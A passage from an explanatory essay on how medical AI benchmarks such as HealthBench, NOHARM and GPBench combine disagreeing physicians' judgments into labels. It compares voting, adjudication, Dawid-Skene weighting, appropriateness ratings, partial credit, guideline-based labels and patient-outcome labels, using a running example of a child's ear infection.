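That figure assumes that the missing information causes the extra splits. The odds ratio matches the raw rates, so the comparison apparently doesn't adjust for the criteria involved. Vague prompts may come with criteria that are harder to apply, in which case fixing the prompts would help less. But a separate set of tags shows a similar pattern, with physicians splitting on 35.3% of cases without enough context and 25.8% of those with enough.

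The odds ratio of 1.01 for genuine medical uncertainty is more surprising. If doctors don't know which treatment is better, they would presumably disagree more about an answer that recommends one. There are several reasons not to take this result as evidence that they don't disagree more.

Although only two physicians marked each case, the average over 2,376 cases is still informative. The 95% interval for the true split rate runs from about 11% to 16%, so a modest effect is possible, but one as large as the effect of missing context is not. However, two marks per case are too few to show how deeply physicians are divided on each case. A split rate of 13.4% could mean that every case divides physicians at large 93 to 7, or that just over a quarter of the cases divide them evenly and the rest not at all.

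A more serious problem is that the physicians judged whether an answer met a criterion rather than choosing a treatment. Two physicians can agree on that judgment while disagreeing about how to treat the patient. For the ear infection, one might prescribe amoxicillin and the other might observe the child, but both would still agree that an answer presenting both options meets the criterion "explains that either choice is reasonable".

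Many of the tagged cases probably have criteria like this. The overall split rate in the tagged cases works out to 19.2%, the same rate Borgohain and Mariathas report for HealthBench's hedging theme, which tests how well an answer expresses uncertainty. If the tagged cases are that theme, the result covers only situations in which the desired answer states that the medicine is uncertain.

The tagging method also makes agreement more likely. Physicians assigned the tags by consensus, so they had already agreed that the uncertainty in these prompts was genuine. Each tag applies to a whole prompt, even though the uncertainty may be irrelevant to a particular criterion. For example, a question about an uncertain treatment can have a criterion about clear language.

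Physicians do disagree when they have to choose between two defensible options. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 25 physicians 50 dilemmas, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharge them. All the physicians had the same facts, including the wishes of the patient or the patient's representative. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.244, and in 24 of the 50 cases neither option won more than 70% of the votes. In the median case, the vote was about 18 to 7.

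These results show that physicians can disagree widely even when no facts are missing. They don't measure how often this happens in practice, because the researchers designed the dilemmas to bring values into conflict and didn't let the physicians defer or choose a third option. The 1.01 is probably about right for grading answers against rubrics that reward admitting uncertainty, but it shouldn't be used to predict how physicians would vote on which treatment is correct.

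### Risk, training and slips of attention

Physicians split on 13.2% of cases even when the prompt has no uncertainty. HealthBench, which Borgohain and Mariathas quote, lists several possible reasons, including differences in specialisation, risk tolerance and perceived severity, but doesn't measure how much each contributes.

Different thresholds for risk are the most plausible of these explanations. Two physicians can see the same flaw in an answer and disagree about whether it is serious enough to fail the answer. The Stanford reviewers also judged whether each answer contained errors that could harm a patient. By majority vote none did, but for each model at least one physician considered 22 of the 66 answers potentially harmful. Some physicians counted an invented reference as a potential harm and others didn't.

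Kappa for these harm judgments was only 0.093, although the counts imply that pairs of physicians agreed at least 82% of the time on average. As in the top row of the kappa example, nearly all of their agreement was on answers that both considered harmless.

Thresholds matter most for borderline answers. Zheng and colleagues found that the two ClinConsensus groups often disagreed about answers that were broadly plausible but left something important implicit, such as when to seek emergency care or which patients should not take a drug. When one physician gives credit for what an answer implies and another wants it stated, having to mark it "met" or "not met" turns a small difference of degree into a complete disagreement.

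Training must matter too, but these studies provide little evidence of how much. In HealthBench, physicians marking cases in their apparent specialty were no more or less likely to disagree. However, Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases they had marked, and they say the test could easily have missed a real effect.

There is better evidence that physicians are less willing to commit to a judgment outside their field. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared the realism of simulated patients in 41 scenarios. A gastroenterologist rated the patients "comparable" in 22 scenarios, mostly from other specialties. Philipp and colleagues let physicians abstain when they lacked the expertise to judge an answer. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. HealthBench's marking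 scheme has no such option, so some of its disagreements may come from physicians who would rather have abstained.

Physicians from different regions might grade the same answer differently. For example, a physician who learned to prescribe antibiotics for every ear infection might mark an answer wrong for recommending observation. None of these analyses compares physicians from different countries on the same answers, so the size of the effect is unknown.

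Some marks are slips, where a physician misses a sentence or would decide differently on another day. Measuring this requires showing physicians the same case twice, which nobody did for HealthBench. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-read breast biopsies with atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer) and repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. From this, Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that inconsistency within individual physicians could account for 20% to 40% of the case-specific remainder. This estimate is little more than a guess, because atypia is notoriously hard to classify and judging a written answer is a different task.

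Many disagreements also turn out to be unimportant on review. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026), pairs of oncologists used hospital records to answer 500 questions about patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The two answers matched for 65.2% of the questions. A senior haematologist then reviewed the rest, dropped 31 questions and settled 143. In 39.2% of the settled disagreements, the two answers were interchangeable, and in another 36.4% the difference had no clinical significance. Only 12 of the 143 (8.4%) could have mattered for the patient.

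## How are several expert opinions turned into one label?

A vote or a senior physician usually decides the label. Both methods produce a single right answer even when physicians are almost evenly divided, and the label does not record that division. Other methods weight physicians by their estimated accuracy, rate each treatment separately, give partial credit, or keep the full distribution of opinions. Rating each treatment separately works best for a question with two good answers.

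The ear infection example shows how much the label depends on the method used to combine opinions. Suppose 60% of physicians would observe the child and 40% would prescribe amoxicillin immediately. The American guideline allows both.

### Votes

A majority vote takes the answer that more than half of the panel chose. This works well if the question has one right answer and the physicians err independently. If each is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). The gain shrinks when physicians share mistakes, and it disappears if all three learned the same outdated guideline.

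For the ear infection, the label depends on who is on the panel. A majority of three physicians would choose observation 65% of the time and amoxicillin 35%, so two research groups that each recruit three physicians would get opposite labels 46% of the time. A panel of nine would choose observation 73% of the time, and a panel of several hundred almost always. The large panel's label is stable, but it only identifies the more popular treatment, and a model that recommends amoxicillin is still marked wrong.

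Real panels show the same partial improvement. In *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (2019), two three-dermatologist panels agreed with each other on the main diagnosis in 71% of cases, while two individual dermatologists, one from each panel, agreed in 58%. Using the other panel would still have changed the label in 29% of cases.

A unanimous rule gives a label only when all the experts agree. Three physicians would all choose observation 22% of the time and amoxicillin 6% of the time, leaving no label the other 72% of the time. How those unlabelled questions are handled matters more than the vote. PubMedQA drops them, which removes the disputed cases. The MedQA audit kept the official answer unless all three reviewers objected, an approach that favours whoever wrote that answer.

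### Adjudication by a senior physician

GPBench is a Chinese benchmark that tests models on the work of a general practitioner. In one part, models answer 70 real outpatient cases in free text, and a panel of three general practitioners scores the answers (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark*). All three first train on sample cases. Two of them, each with over ten years' experience, then score each answer independently against detailed criteria. If their scores for any item differ by more than 10 points, the third, who has fifteen years' experience, decides, or the panel meets to reach a consensus.

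This procedure assumes that two physicians are right when they roughly agree, and that a more senior physician is right when they don't. Nobody reviews the scores if both physicians overlook the same dangerous omission, or if their scores are nine points apart.

For the ear infection, one practitioner might give a plan to observe the child 90 points out of 100, while the other gives it 60 because it delays antibiotics. The third then decides the score. If the third is picked at random from the same profession, which favours observation 60–40, the result is the same as a majority vote. The first two both favour observation 36% of the time and split 48% of the time, and the third sides with observation in 60% of the splits, so observation again wins 65% of the time. The procedure takes less physician time than a full vote because the third physician reads only the disputed cases. It is more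 accurate than a vote only if the adjudicator has something the others lacked, such as more expertise, more time or a chance to read their reasoning.

The adjudicator can decide a large share of the labels. For ER-Reason, an emergency medicine benchmark, Mehandru and colleagues had a third physician decide the score whenever the first two disagreed. This happened for nearly half of the scores.

Senior reviewers sometimes overturn a consensus. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026), panels of two specialists reviewed 300 cases from a South African hospital, first alone and then together, and agreed on a diagnosis for each. The researchers sent 20 cases in which these diagnoses differed most from the models' consensus to the two most senior panels, which saw both the original panels' and the models' diagnoses. Bassett and colleagues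 report that the results favoured the models over the original panels.

So two specialists can agree on a wrong label. But these 20 cases were the most extreme disagreements, so we can't use them to estimate how often the other 280 labels are wrong. The senior physicians may also have accepted some diagnoses from the models that they would not have reached on their own.

Even a perfect adjudicator can't settle every case. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Annotation uncertainty comes from mistakes, inexperience or poor labelling tools, and recruiting more physicians or training them better reduces it. Inherent uncertainty comes from having too little information about the patient, and they argue that it generally remains even after adjudication. The ear infection is a third kind of problem, because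 the doctor has all the relevant findings and the adjudicator has nothing to discover.

### Estimating each physician's error rate

Voting counts every expert equally, while adjudication relies on seniority. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed estimating each person's reliability from the answers. They were addressing errors in patient records, which often can't be checked against a true answer.

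The method alternates between two steps, as the documentation for Toloka's *DawidSkene* program explains. The first uses the current best guess at the true answers to estimate how often each person errs. The second uses those error rates to recalculate how likely each answer is to be true. The steps repeat until the estimates barely change.

The full model has a table of error rates for each physician, which gives the probability of each response for each possible true answer. The table can therefore show that a physician overprescribes antibiotics but rarely misses a child who needs them. In the simpler example below, each physician has a single accuracy, and both treatments are equally likely at the start. Physicians A, B and C choose a treatment for five children, the last of whom is the 18-month-old.

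| Child | A | B | C | Leading answer | Share of votes | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | amoxicillin | amoxicillin | amoxicillin | amoxicillin | 100% | 96% | 97% |
| 2 | observe | observe | observe | observe | 100% | 96% | 97% |
| 3 | amoxicillin | amoxicillin | observe | amoxicillin | 67% | 85% | 94% |
| 4 | observe | amoxicillin | amoxicillin | amoxicillin | 67% | 74% | 74% |
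| 5 | observe | observe | amoxicillin | observe | 67% | 85% | 94% |

Round 1 starts from the vote shares. A's expected number of correct answers is 1 + 1 + 0.67 + 0.33 + 0.67 = 3.67 out of 5, an accuracy of 0.73. The same calculation gives 0.80 for B and 0.67 for C.

With an accuracy of 0.73, A's vote has odds of about 2.75 to 1 of being correct (0.733 / 0.267). The odds are 4 to 1 for B's vote and 2 to 1 for C's. For child 5, A and B chose observation and C chose amoxicillin, so the odds on observation are 2.75 × 4 / 2 = 5.5 to 1, or 85%.

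Round 2 repeats both steps with the new percentages. C twice disagreed with both colleagues, and those answers now look more like mistakes, so C's accuracy falls to 0.59. A's rises to 0.77 and B's to 0.87. The odds on observation for child 5 become 15.6 to 1, a probability of 94%, and a third round would raise it to 97%, even though the three votes on that child haven't changed.

If C is careless, the method works as intended. But Dawid and Skene's model assumes that every question has exactly one true answer, and it counts any other answer as an error. The 94% is the probability that observation is the true answer, not the share of physicians who would choose it. No value could mean that both treatments are right. Even 50% would mean that one of them is wrong, with each equally likely to be. Choosing a treatment that the guideline allows also lowers C's estimated accuracy, so C's votes count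 for less on the other children.

Adding physicians makes this worse. Suppose 100 physicians, who each answered 80% of other questions correctly, split 60–40 in favor of observation for the ear infection. Each vote multiplies the odds on its answer by 4, so a 20-vote lead puts the odds on observation at 4²⁰ to 1, or over a trillion to one.

The model also assumes that physicians err independently and that their error rates don't depend on how hard the case is. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) uses error rates of this kind to simulate nine dermatologists labelling each of about 25,000 skin images. The simulated disagreement depends only on the condition, so the dermatologists disagree about an obvious melanoma as often as about a borderline one. The paper calls this a deliberate simplification. Later models described in *Deep learning from crowds* add a difficulty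 for each item. That would make the method less certain about the ear infection, but it would still assume there is one true answer.

It is unclear how much weighting physicians this way would improve clinical benchmarks. In HealthBench, differences in physicians' overall strictness explained little of their disagreement. Some physicians could still be more careless than others without being stricter, but there may be few consistently bad graders.

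### Rating each action separately

In the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, experts rate each possible action instead of choosing a single best answer. They score each action from 1 to 9 according to whether its expected benefits outweigh its expected harms. Scores of 7 to 9 mean the action is appropriate, 4 to 6 that its value is uncertain, and 1 to 3 that it is inappropriate.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, since revised and expanded) uses a version of this scale to test models' advice to physicians. NOHARM has 100 cases based on questions that primary care physicians sent to specialists at Stanford, plus 1,000 variants. The team drew up 4,249 possible actions, about 42 per case, by asking eight language models for good and bad recommendations and merging the duplicates. Twenty-nine physicians rated the actions. Each action had three raters, at least two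 of them specialists, who did not see one another's scores. This produced 12,747 ratings.

The ratings also determine how serious a mistake is. Leaving out an action rated 9, or recommending one rated 1, counts as potentially severe harm. A rating of 8 or 2 makes the harm moderate, and 7 or 3 makes it mild. The main score gives mild, moderate and severe harms weights of 1, 8 and 24.

For the ear infection, three physicians might rate observation with follow-up 8, 8 and 7, amoxicillin 7, 7 and 8, and a CT scan 1, 1 and 2. Both treatments are then labeled appropriate, whereas a vote between them would select only one. But NOHARM's scoring requires an answer to include every appropriate action, so an answer that recommends only observation would lose marks for omitting amoxicillin. To prevent this, physicians could mark actions as equivalent alternatives. The label is then fair only if someone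 noticed that the two treatments are alternatives, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that marking actions this way simplifies how decisions depend on one another in real care.

The reported concordance among the physicians was 95.5%. An action counts as concordant if its highest and lowest ratings are no more than two points apart. This allowance comes from the original RAND/UCLA method and is reasonable for finding actions that a panel broadly supports, but it may make the physicians' agreement look closer than it was.

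Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 count as concordant, even though they class leaving out the action as a mild, a moderate and a severe harm, with weights that differ up to 24-fold. If physicians agreed only on whether each action was good or bad, and then chose at random among 7, 8 and 9 for good actions and among 1, 2 and 3 for bad ones, concordance would be 100%. The 95.5% is therefore good evidence that they agreed on whether actions were good or bad, but almost no evidence of whether they agreed on the severity of harm.

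By a stricter measure, 84% of the actions had ratings no more than one point apart. If each physician picked randomly among three equally likely values, 56% of the actions would meet this standard. But if each physician chose the middle value 60% of the time and the outer values 20% each, chance would produce 81%. It's hard to tell how much of the 84% reflects real agreement on severity without knowing how the ratings were spread.

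The cases were also easier to agree on than everyday ones. Both figures cover only appropriate and inappropriate actions, not the uncertain ones, where opinions probably differed most. A case entered the benchmark only if every specialist who reviewed it approved both the case and its recommendations, and in 61% of cases somebody first adjusted the recommendations or supplied missing details. These are sensible ways to make good labels, but they mean the 95.5% shouldn't be compared with the agreement rates of physicians marking unselected answers.

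Wu and colleagues call judgments of severe harm "inherently noisy" and label a harm severe only if all three physicians consider it severe. If only two do, they label it moderate. Under this rule, individual models' advice could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. A majority rule would also count harms that only two physicians consider severe, so its rates would be at least that high.

### Partial credit for minority answers

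Medical educators developed script concordance testing to assess how doctors reason when the evidence is unclear. A question describes a patient, proposes a diagnosis or treatment, and then adds a new fact. The test taker rates how much the fact strengthens or weakens the case for the proposal, on the same −2 to +2 scale as in ER-Reason. A panel of experts answers the same question. An answer's score is the number of experts who gave it divided by the number who gave the most common answer.

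Suppose a doctor is considering amoxicillin for the child and learns that the parents live beside the clinic and can come back at any time. Ten experts judge how this affects the case for starting the drug now:

| Answer | Experts | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Somewhat less appropriate (−1) | 6 | 6/6 = 1 |
| No change (0) | 3 | 3/6 = 0.5 |
| Much less appropriate (−2) | 1 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| More appropriate (+1 or +2) | 0 | 0 |

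McCoy and colleagues published a test of this kind for language models in *NEJM AI* in 2025. It has 750 questions from ten international datasets, nine of them newly released, according to PC Med Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*. The preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, presents the test as a way to measure reasoning that licensing exams miss. According to Mehandru and colleagues, models consistently scored below expert clinicians and did considerably worse than on standard multiple-choice tests. AusDoc's *AI can't beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* reports that they often did worse than senior residents too, and attributes this to overconfidence. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

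Part of the gap could come from the scoring. In the example, a model that answers −2 earns 0.17, while one that answers 0 earns 0.5. But the first answer matches most of the experts' view that the fact weakens the case for amoxicillin, and the second does not. A model that habitually chooses the ends of the scale will lose marks even when it is right about whether the evidence strengthens or weakens the case. This habit may be what overconfidence amounts to on such a test. It is a fault if the model overstates how much a finding matters, but a different fault from misunderstanding the finding. Mehandru and colleagues avoid the problem in their own benchmark by making the penalty grow with the distance between the two scores, so an answer that is one point off loses a quarter as many marks as one that is four points off.

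Credit also depends heavily on the panel. If physicians at large are evenly divided between two answers, a panel of ten will split five to five only 25% of the time. Otherwise, one answer loses credit even though both are equally popular. This is one reason the method traditionally needs a large panel, which is expensive. Mehandru and colleagues used only three physicians and a consensus score.

A more basic objection is that popularity is a poor measure of whether an answer is right. If six of ten experts would observe the child and four would prescribe amoxicillin, a model that recommends amoxicillin earns 0.67, even though the guideline doesn't rank amoxicillin below observation. A wrong answer also earns partial credit if a single expert misreads the question and chooses it.

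On the question in the table, a randomly chosen panel member would score 0.77 on average (0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.17). Only someone who always gives the most popular answer would score 100%, so a model's score should be compared with individual experts' scores instead.

### Keeping the spread of opinion

Dermatologists who diagnose from a photograph often list several possible conditions in order of likelihood. *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* turns these lists into one set of weights. A dermatologist's first choice gets a weight of 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3. The paper adds up the weights for each condition, then scales the totals so that they sum to 1.

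Ranked lists preserve the lower-ranked choices that a vote discards. Suppose two physicians put observation first and amoxicillin second for the ear infection, and a third lists only amoxicillin. Observation wins a vote on first choices 2–1. If a first place counts as 1 and a second place as 1/2, observation gets 1 + 1 = 2 and amoxicillin gets 1/2 + 1/2 + 1 = 2, so they tie.

Evaluators have then typically taken the condition with the most weight as the truth and discarded the rest. Stutz and colleagues keep the distribution and allow for the fact that a few physicians can give only a rough estimate of it. They call a possible distribution, such as 60% observation and 40% amoxicillin, a set of plausibilities. Their method draws many such distributions that fit the physicians' answers and records the top option in each. The annotation certainty is the share of draws that have the most common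 top option.

If ten physicians vote 6–4 for observation over amoxicillin, and every split of opinion was considered equally likely beforehand, the probability that observation is the more popular treatment is 73%. If 100 physicians vote 60–40, the probability is 98%. More votes make it clearer which treatment is more popular, but the estimated split stays close to 60–40. With the same 100 votes, Dawid and Skene's method would put the probability that amoxicillin is wrong close to 100%.

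The result also depends on how much the evaluators trust the physicians, which Stutz and colleagues represent with a reliability parameter. For example, counting each of the ten votes three times would raise the 73% to 86%. Since the right value is hard to determine, they report results for a range of values. On the dermatology data, changing the parameter moved models' measured performance by several percentage points, enough to affect which model looked best. They also found that scoring against only the top condition had made models look much better than they were.

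A companion paper, *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2023), measures what is lost by using a single label. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible diagnoses that should contain the right one a chosen share of the time. With that share set to 72% using one label per case, the sets fell short by 10% on average when checked against the experts' full annotations.

Some clinicians also want labels that record disagreement. *The problem with the 'truth'*, an article on endometriosis, points out that imaging, surgical reports and tissue samples often conflict. It suggests that if three radiologists interpret an ultrasound sign differently, the label could show the distribution of their opinions instead of a forced consensus.

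Keeping the distribution still doesn't guarantee credit for a defensible minority answer. Stutz and colleagues' adjusted accuracy measures how often an answer matches the top-ranked option. For the ear infection, amoxicillin would score 27% with ten physicians and 2% with 100, even though 40% of physicians chose it in both cases. They also adapt a measure called average overlap, which compares whole ranked lists and would penalise amoxicillin less.

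Their model infers the distribution from the physicians' answers alone, without using the case itself, so it can't easily distinguish a difficult case from careless labelling. It was also built for diagnosis, where the patient has one true condition and the percentages describe uncertainty about which one. For treatment questions, because the percentages have to add up to 100%, a 60–40 split could mean that only one treatment is right and it is uncertain which, or that both are right and physicians differ in which they prefer.

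Suppose the ear infection question had left out the child's temperature. Physicians might again split 60–40, this time because some assumed a high fever. The distribution would be the same as for the complete question, even though the complete question is ambiguous and this one is underspecified. Distinguishing the two cases requires asking the physicians whether each treatment is acceptable and whether they have enough facts to decide.

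## Can guidelines or patient outcomes settle what physicians dispute?

Guidelines and patient outcomes can settle some disputes between physicians. A guideline can show that a physician has a fact wrong, and a biopsy can show which of two diagnoses was right. Neither can settle a choice between two reasonable treatments, and a patient's record provides weaker evidence than it seems to about which treatment was better.

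In 5,105 HealthBench cases, two physicians judged whether an answer was free of factual errors. They disagreed on 1,258, according to counts in Kaul and Khurshid's *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026). If each answer either contains an error or doesn't, one physician in every split pair is wrong, so at least 12% of all the judgments are wrong. The judgments alone can't show which ones, so it is appealing to look beyond opinion.

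### The case for guidelines

Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks* that HealthBench relies on expert opinion where it should rely on strong clinical evidence, so its labels may preserve regional biases and individual clinicians' habits. They consider this problem worst for low- and middle-income countries, where the benchmark's sparse coverage of neglected tropical diseases matters more and its criteria may not match local guidelines.

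They propose linking each rubric criterion to a specific version of a clinical guideline and giving more weight to criteria with better evidence under GRADE, a standard system for rating medical evidence. They also propose "contextual override logic", presumably for patients or clinics that the guideline doesn't fit, and later using feedback from patient outcomes.

*GAPS* (2025) adds that physicians set HealthBench's weights without a transparent rationale. If a rubric gives 8 points for arranging follow-up and 4 for advice on pain relief, nobody can check whether follow-up should count twice as much. *GAPS* generates its criteria from guidelines instead.

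Google researchers have since done this on a large scale. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) started from 436 monographs in BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians. A language model turns each monograph's treatment advice into a decision tree and writes a patient case that fits one path through it. The recommendation at the end of that path is the reference standard. Anyone who disputes a label can look up the passage behind it, and the team can regenerate the labels when the passage changes.

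### Do physicians' criteria already follow guidelines?

Kaul and Khurshid checked whether guidelines support the criteria in HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor to HealthBench with 525 conversations started by clinicians and 1,135 physician-written criteria. A language model first flagged 150 criteria that weren't about medicine, such as those on formatting, and the two researchers verified each by hand. An agent running on Gemini 3 Flash Preview then searched authoritative guidelines for a passage supporting each remaining criterion.

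| Result | Criteria | Share of clinical criteria |
|---|---|---|
| A guideline passage supports the criterion | 881 | 89.4% |
| The guideline doesn't mention it | 67 | 6.8% |
| The guideline contradicts it | 28 | 2.8% |
| The guideline notes a lack of consensus or evidence | 9 | 0.9% |
| Not clinical | 150 | – |

After inspecting the results, Kaul and Khurshid assume an error rate of at most 3% and lower the first figure to 86%. This adjustment hardly changes the main result, but 3% of 985 criteria is about 30, more than the 28 that the agent marked as contradicted. The real number of contradictions could therefore be close to zero or about twice the agent's count.

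If the 86% is roughly right, replacing these physicians' opinions with guidelines would change fewer labels than Mutisya and colleagues' argument suggests. The figure is only indirect evidence about HealthBench itself, which also covers conversations with the public. It also doesn't address their regional complaint, because a criterion can match one country's guideline and conflict with another's.

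A passage that supports one answer also doesn't show that other answers are wrong. For the child's ear infection, one criterion could require amoxicillin and another observation, and an agent could find passages supporting both.

Kaul and Khurshid interpret the 86% differently. Large studies find that actual care follows guidelines only about 55% to 60% of the time, so they suspect that physicians defer to documents when writing benchmark criteria and hold back some of their own expertise. A simpler explanation is that physicians know the guidelines but leave things out when they are busy. In Bergamaschi and colleagues' study, nine primary care physicians wrote plans for 200 invented patients, and only 50.5% of the plans fully followed the guidance. Most of the shortfall came from omissions, and just 2% of plans had a major fault such as an unsafe dose. But more than half of the cases were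 hospital or specialist ones, so these physicians may not have known all the relevant guidance.

### Which guideline, and which edition?

The label for the ear infection depends on the country. *Antibiotic treatment of acute and recurrent otitis media in children*, an Italian consensus statement, summarizes the British position given below. *Antibiotic use and adherence to Finnish treatment guidelines* is the source for the Finnish position.

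| Country | Advice | Amoxicillin now | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Either, for this child | Right | Right |
| Britain | Immediate antibiotics only in more severe cases, such as both ears infected in a child under two, or discharge | Probably wrong | Right |
| Finland | Antibiotics generally, with observation as an option | Right, and usually preferred | Allowed |

Guidelines often conflict between regions. Bergamaschi and colleagues compared the US and International editions of 82 monographs on topics where recommendations differ, and wrote 731 patient cases whose correct treatment depends on the edition. Without reference material, the Gemini models scored on average 11.1 percentage points higher against the US standard than against the International one. Giving a model the wrong region's edition lowered its score sharply. A benchmark therefore has to identify the guideline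 it uses and include the patient's location in each question.

Guidelines also go out of date. Between December 2025 and September 2026, BMJ revised 283 of the US monographs, and 140 of the revisions substantively changed the clinical advice. A benchmark that copied its answers from the monographs in December would have had some wrong answers by September, though far fewer than half, because each monograph contains many recommendations (the pipeline produced about 92 patients per US monograph).

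Even a current, local guideline may not fit the patient. Kaul and Khurshid describe an 87-year-old woman who took diltiazem for her heart. The drug made her feet swell, the furosemide she took for the swelling worsened her low potassium, and she also took potassium tablets. Her physician stopped the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide. OpenEvidence, an AI service that cites guidelines, recommended more furosemide, because guidelines rarely cover side effects that someone has mistaken for disease. However, ChatGPT for Clinicians, which also cited current guidance, recommended stopping diltiazem because it can be dangerous in a weakened heart, although it didn't connect the drug with the swelling.

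In *Safety of a large language model based clinical decision support*, Wanyama, Kiptinness and colleagues review an AI system in 16 Kenyan clinics. They report that its advice agreed with local guidelines in 1,455 of 1,469 records (99%), but that safety assessments still identified actively harmful output.

Guidelines also rely partly on opinion. BMJ Best Practice uses expert opinion where the evidence is scarce or equivocal, and *Utilization of expert opinion in infectious diseases clinical guidelines* maps the practice across guidelines from 136 organisations. A panel that has reviewed the literature is still a better source than one physician marking an answer from memory. Evidence ratings also help evaluators separate recommendations based on trials from those based on the panel's judgment.

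### The case for outcomes

Kaul and Khurshid want to go further and judge correctness by patient outcomes. They argue that a guideline sets a general professional standard and doesn't describe the best treatment for a particular person. Measuring agreement with physicians also means that a model more accurate than they are would lose marks where it disagreed with them. Medicine has been wrong about what works. For example, screening for breast, prostate and lung cancer proved less worthwhile than expected once randomised trials had finished.

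Few evaluations currently use patient outcomes. Kaul and Khurshid examined 789 published evaluations of language models that nominally concerned treatment. They had Gemini 3 Flash Preview classify the evaluations from their titles and abstracts, then checked the results manually. In 702 (89%), the reference standard was a guideline or somebody's opinion. Only 180 of the 789 were reusable benchmarks focused on treatment, and 16 of those used real patient outcomes, all from observational data such as hospital records rather than randomised trials.

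They recommend evaluating models by asking them to predict the results of completed trials, and by using patient records where no trial exists. Evaluating with patient records is much harder than evaluating with completed trials.

### The missing alternative

Suppose the doctor observes the child with the ear infection, and two days later the child is well. These infections usually clear up without treatment, so the child might have recovered just as quickly on amoxicillin. The recovery therefore doesn't show that observation was the right choice. To compare the two choices, we would need to know the child's outcome under both, and the child received only one.

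Imagine 100 such children and what would happen to each under either choice, with "well" meaning recovered by day three. The numbers are invented:

| Children | If given amoxicillin | If observed |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | Well | Well |
| 10 | Well | Still ill |
| 20 | Still ill | Still ill |

If doctors observe all 100 children, 30 will still be ill on day three. Labeling by outcome would mark observation wrong for all 30, although amoxicillin would have helped only ten of them. If doctors treat all 100, the same rule marks amoxicillin right for 80 children, 70 of whom didn't need it. The choice between amoxicillin and observation changes the outcome for only ten children, and no record can identify them. A child's outcome therefore doesn't show whether the doctor's decision was sound.

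Patient outcomes are also hard to use for scoring in practice. If the doctor observed the child and the model recommends amoxicillin, the record doesn't show how the child would have done on amoxicillin.

Comparing groups of patients seems to be the way out, but doctors don't choose treatments at random. Take 200 children, half of whom look a little sicker than the rest. Of those who look better, 80% recover by day three if observed and 90% on amoxicillin. For the others, the figures are 60% and 70%. The drug therefore adds ten percentage points in both groups. Now suppose doctors prescribe it to ten of the children who look better and 90 of those who look sicker:

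- On amoxicillin, 9 + 63 = 72 of 100 children recover.
- Under observation, 72 + 6 = 78 of 100 recover.

Amoxicillin looks six points worse than observation in the records, when it is really ten points better. Analysts can correct for this if the records include how sick each child looked, but often they don't.

A randomised trial solves this by assigning the treatment by chance, but it needs about 300 children per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 80%. Its result is also an average, so it can show that amoxicillin helps ten in 100 children like this one, but not whether this child is among them. Kaul and Khurshid acknowledge this limitation, along with dropouts, small samples and unrepresentative patients. They reply that researchers can model a trial's flaws and use individual patients' data to study subgroups. These methods reduce the problems but don't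 eliminate them.

Kaul and Khurshid's own example of a bad correctness label has the same weakness. A woman had been hospitalized nine times in a year with pancreatitis, which resolved after she took ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug. An automated check based on the drug's official label accepted "ineffective" as correct. Kaul and Khurshid say the answer should be "effective, with low certainty". That seems fair, because her repeated attacks, unlike a single ear infection, give some idea of what would have happened without the drug. But the attacks might still have stopped on their own.

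Better care can also fail to produce a measurable difference in outcomes. Bergamaschi and colleagues cite a cluster-randomised trial in primary care, where an AI system improved treatment plans but did not significantly reduce treatment failure within 14 days. The improved plans may not have helped patients, or most patients may have been going to recover anyway, as with the ear infection, so that the trial couldn't detect a modest benefit.

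### What a later test can settle

Not knowing what would have happened otherwise is much less of a problem for diagnosis, because whether a patient has a disease doesn't depend on what the physicians decide. If two physicians disagree about whether a lump is cancer, a biopsy can usually settle it, and a blood culture can identify the bacterium behind a fever.

*InclusionMed* (2026) uses this approach in a set of 312 published cases from Massachusetts General Hospital. The model is given each case without the final diagnosis, which it has to name. These labels are about as reliable as clinical labels get, though pathologists can misread a biopsy, and patients who never had the test can't be included. The final diagnosis also isn't always what a good doctor should have suspected first. When a common disease explains the symptoms equally well, it is sensible to put it at the top of the list,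 even if the biopsy later reveals a rare one.

Knowing the diagnosis doesn't settle what to do about it. Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026) tests whether models escalate the right patients, using synthetic patients whose true condition is known. Its earlier labels relied on a fixed severity for each condition, and they differed from a new reference on 37 of 142 decided cases. Variation among patients with the same condition caused 25 of these differences. For example, the earlier labels treated anaemia as benign even in someone who was taking a blood thinner and had black stools, a sign of internal bleeding.

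The company replaced those labels with rules that each cite a guideline or a validated clinical rule, and set aside cases that the available facts couldn't settle. AI reviewers produced most of the new reference, so the 37 is not a count of errors confirmed by physicians. Setting cases aside also made the test easier. Under the new reference, 27.0% of models' answers counted as unsafe on the excluded cases, compared with 14.8% on the cases that stayed.

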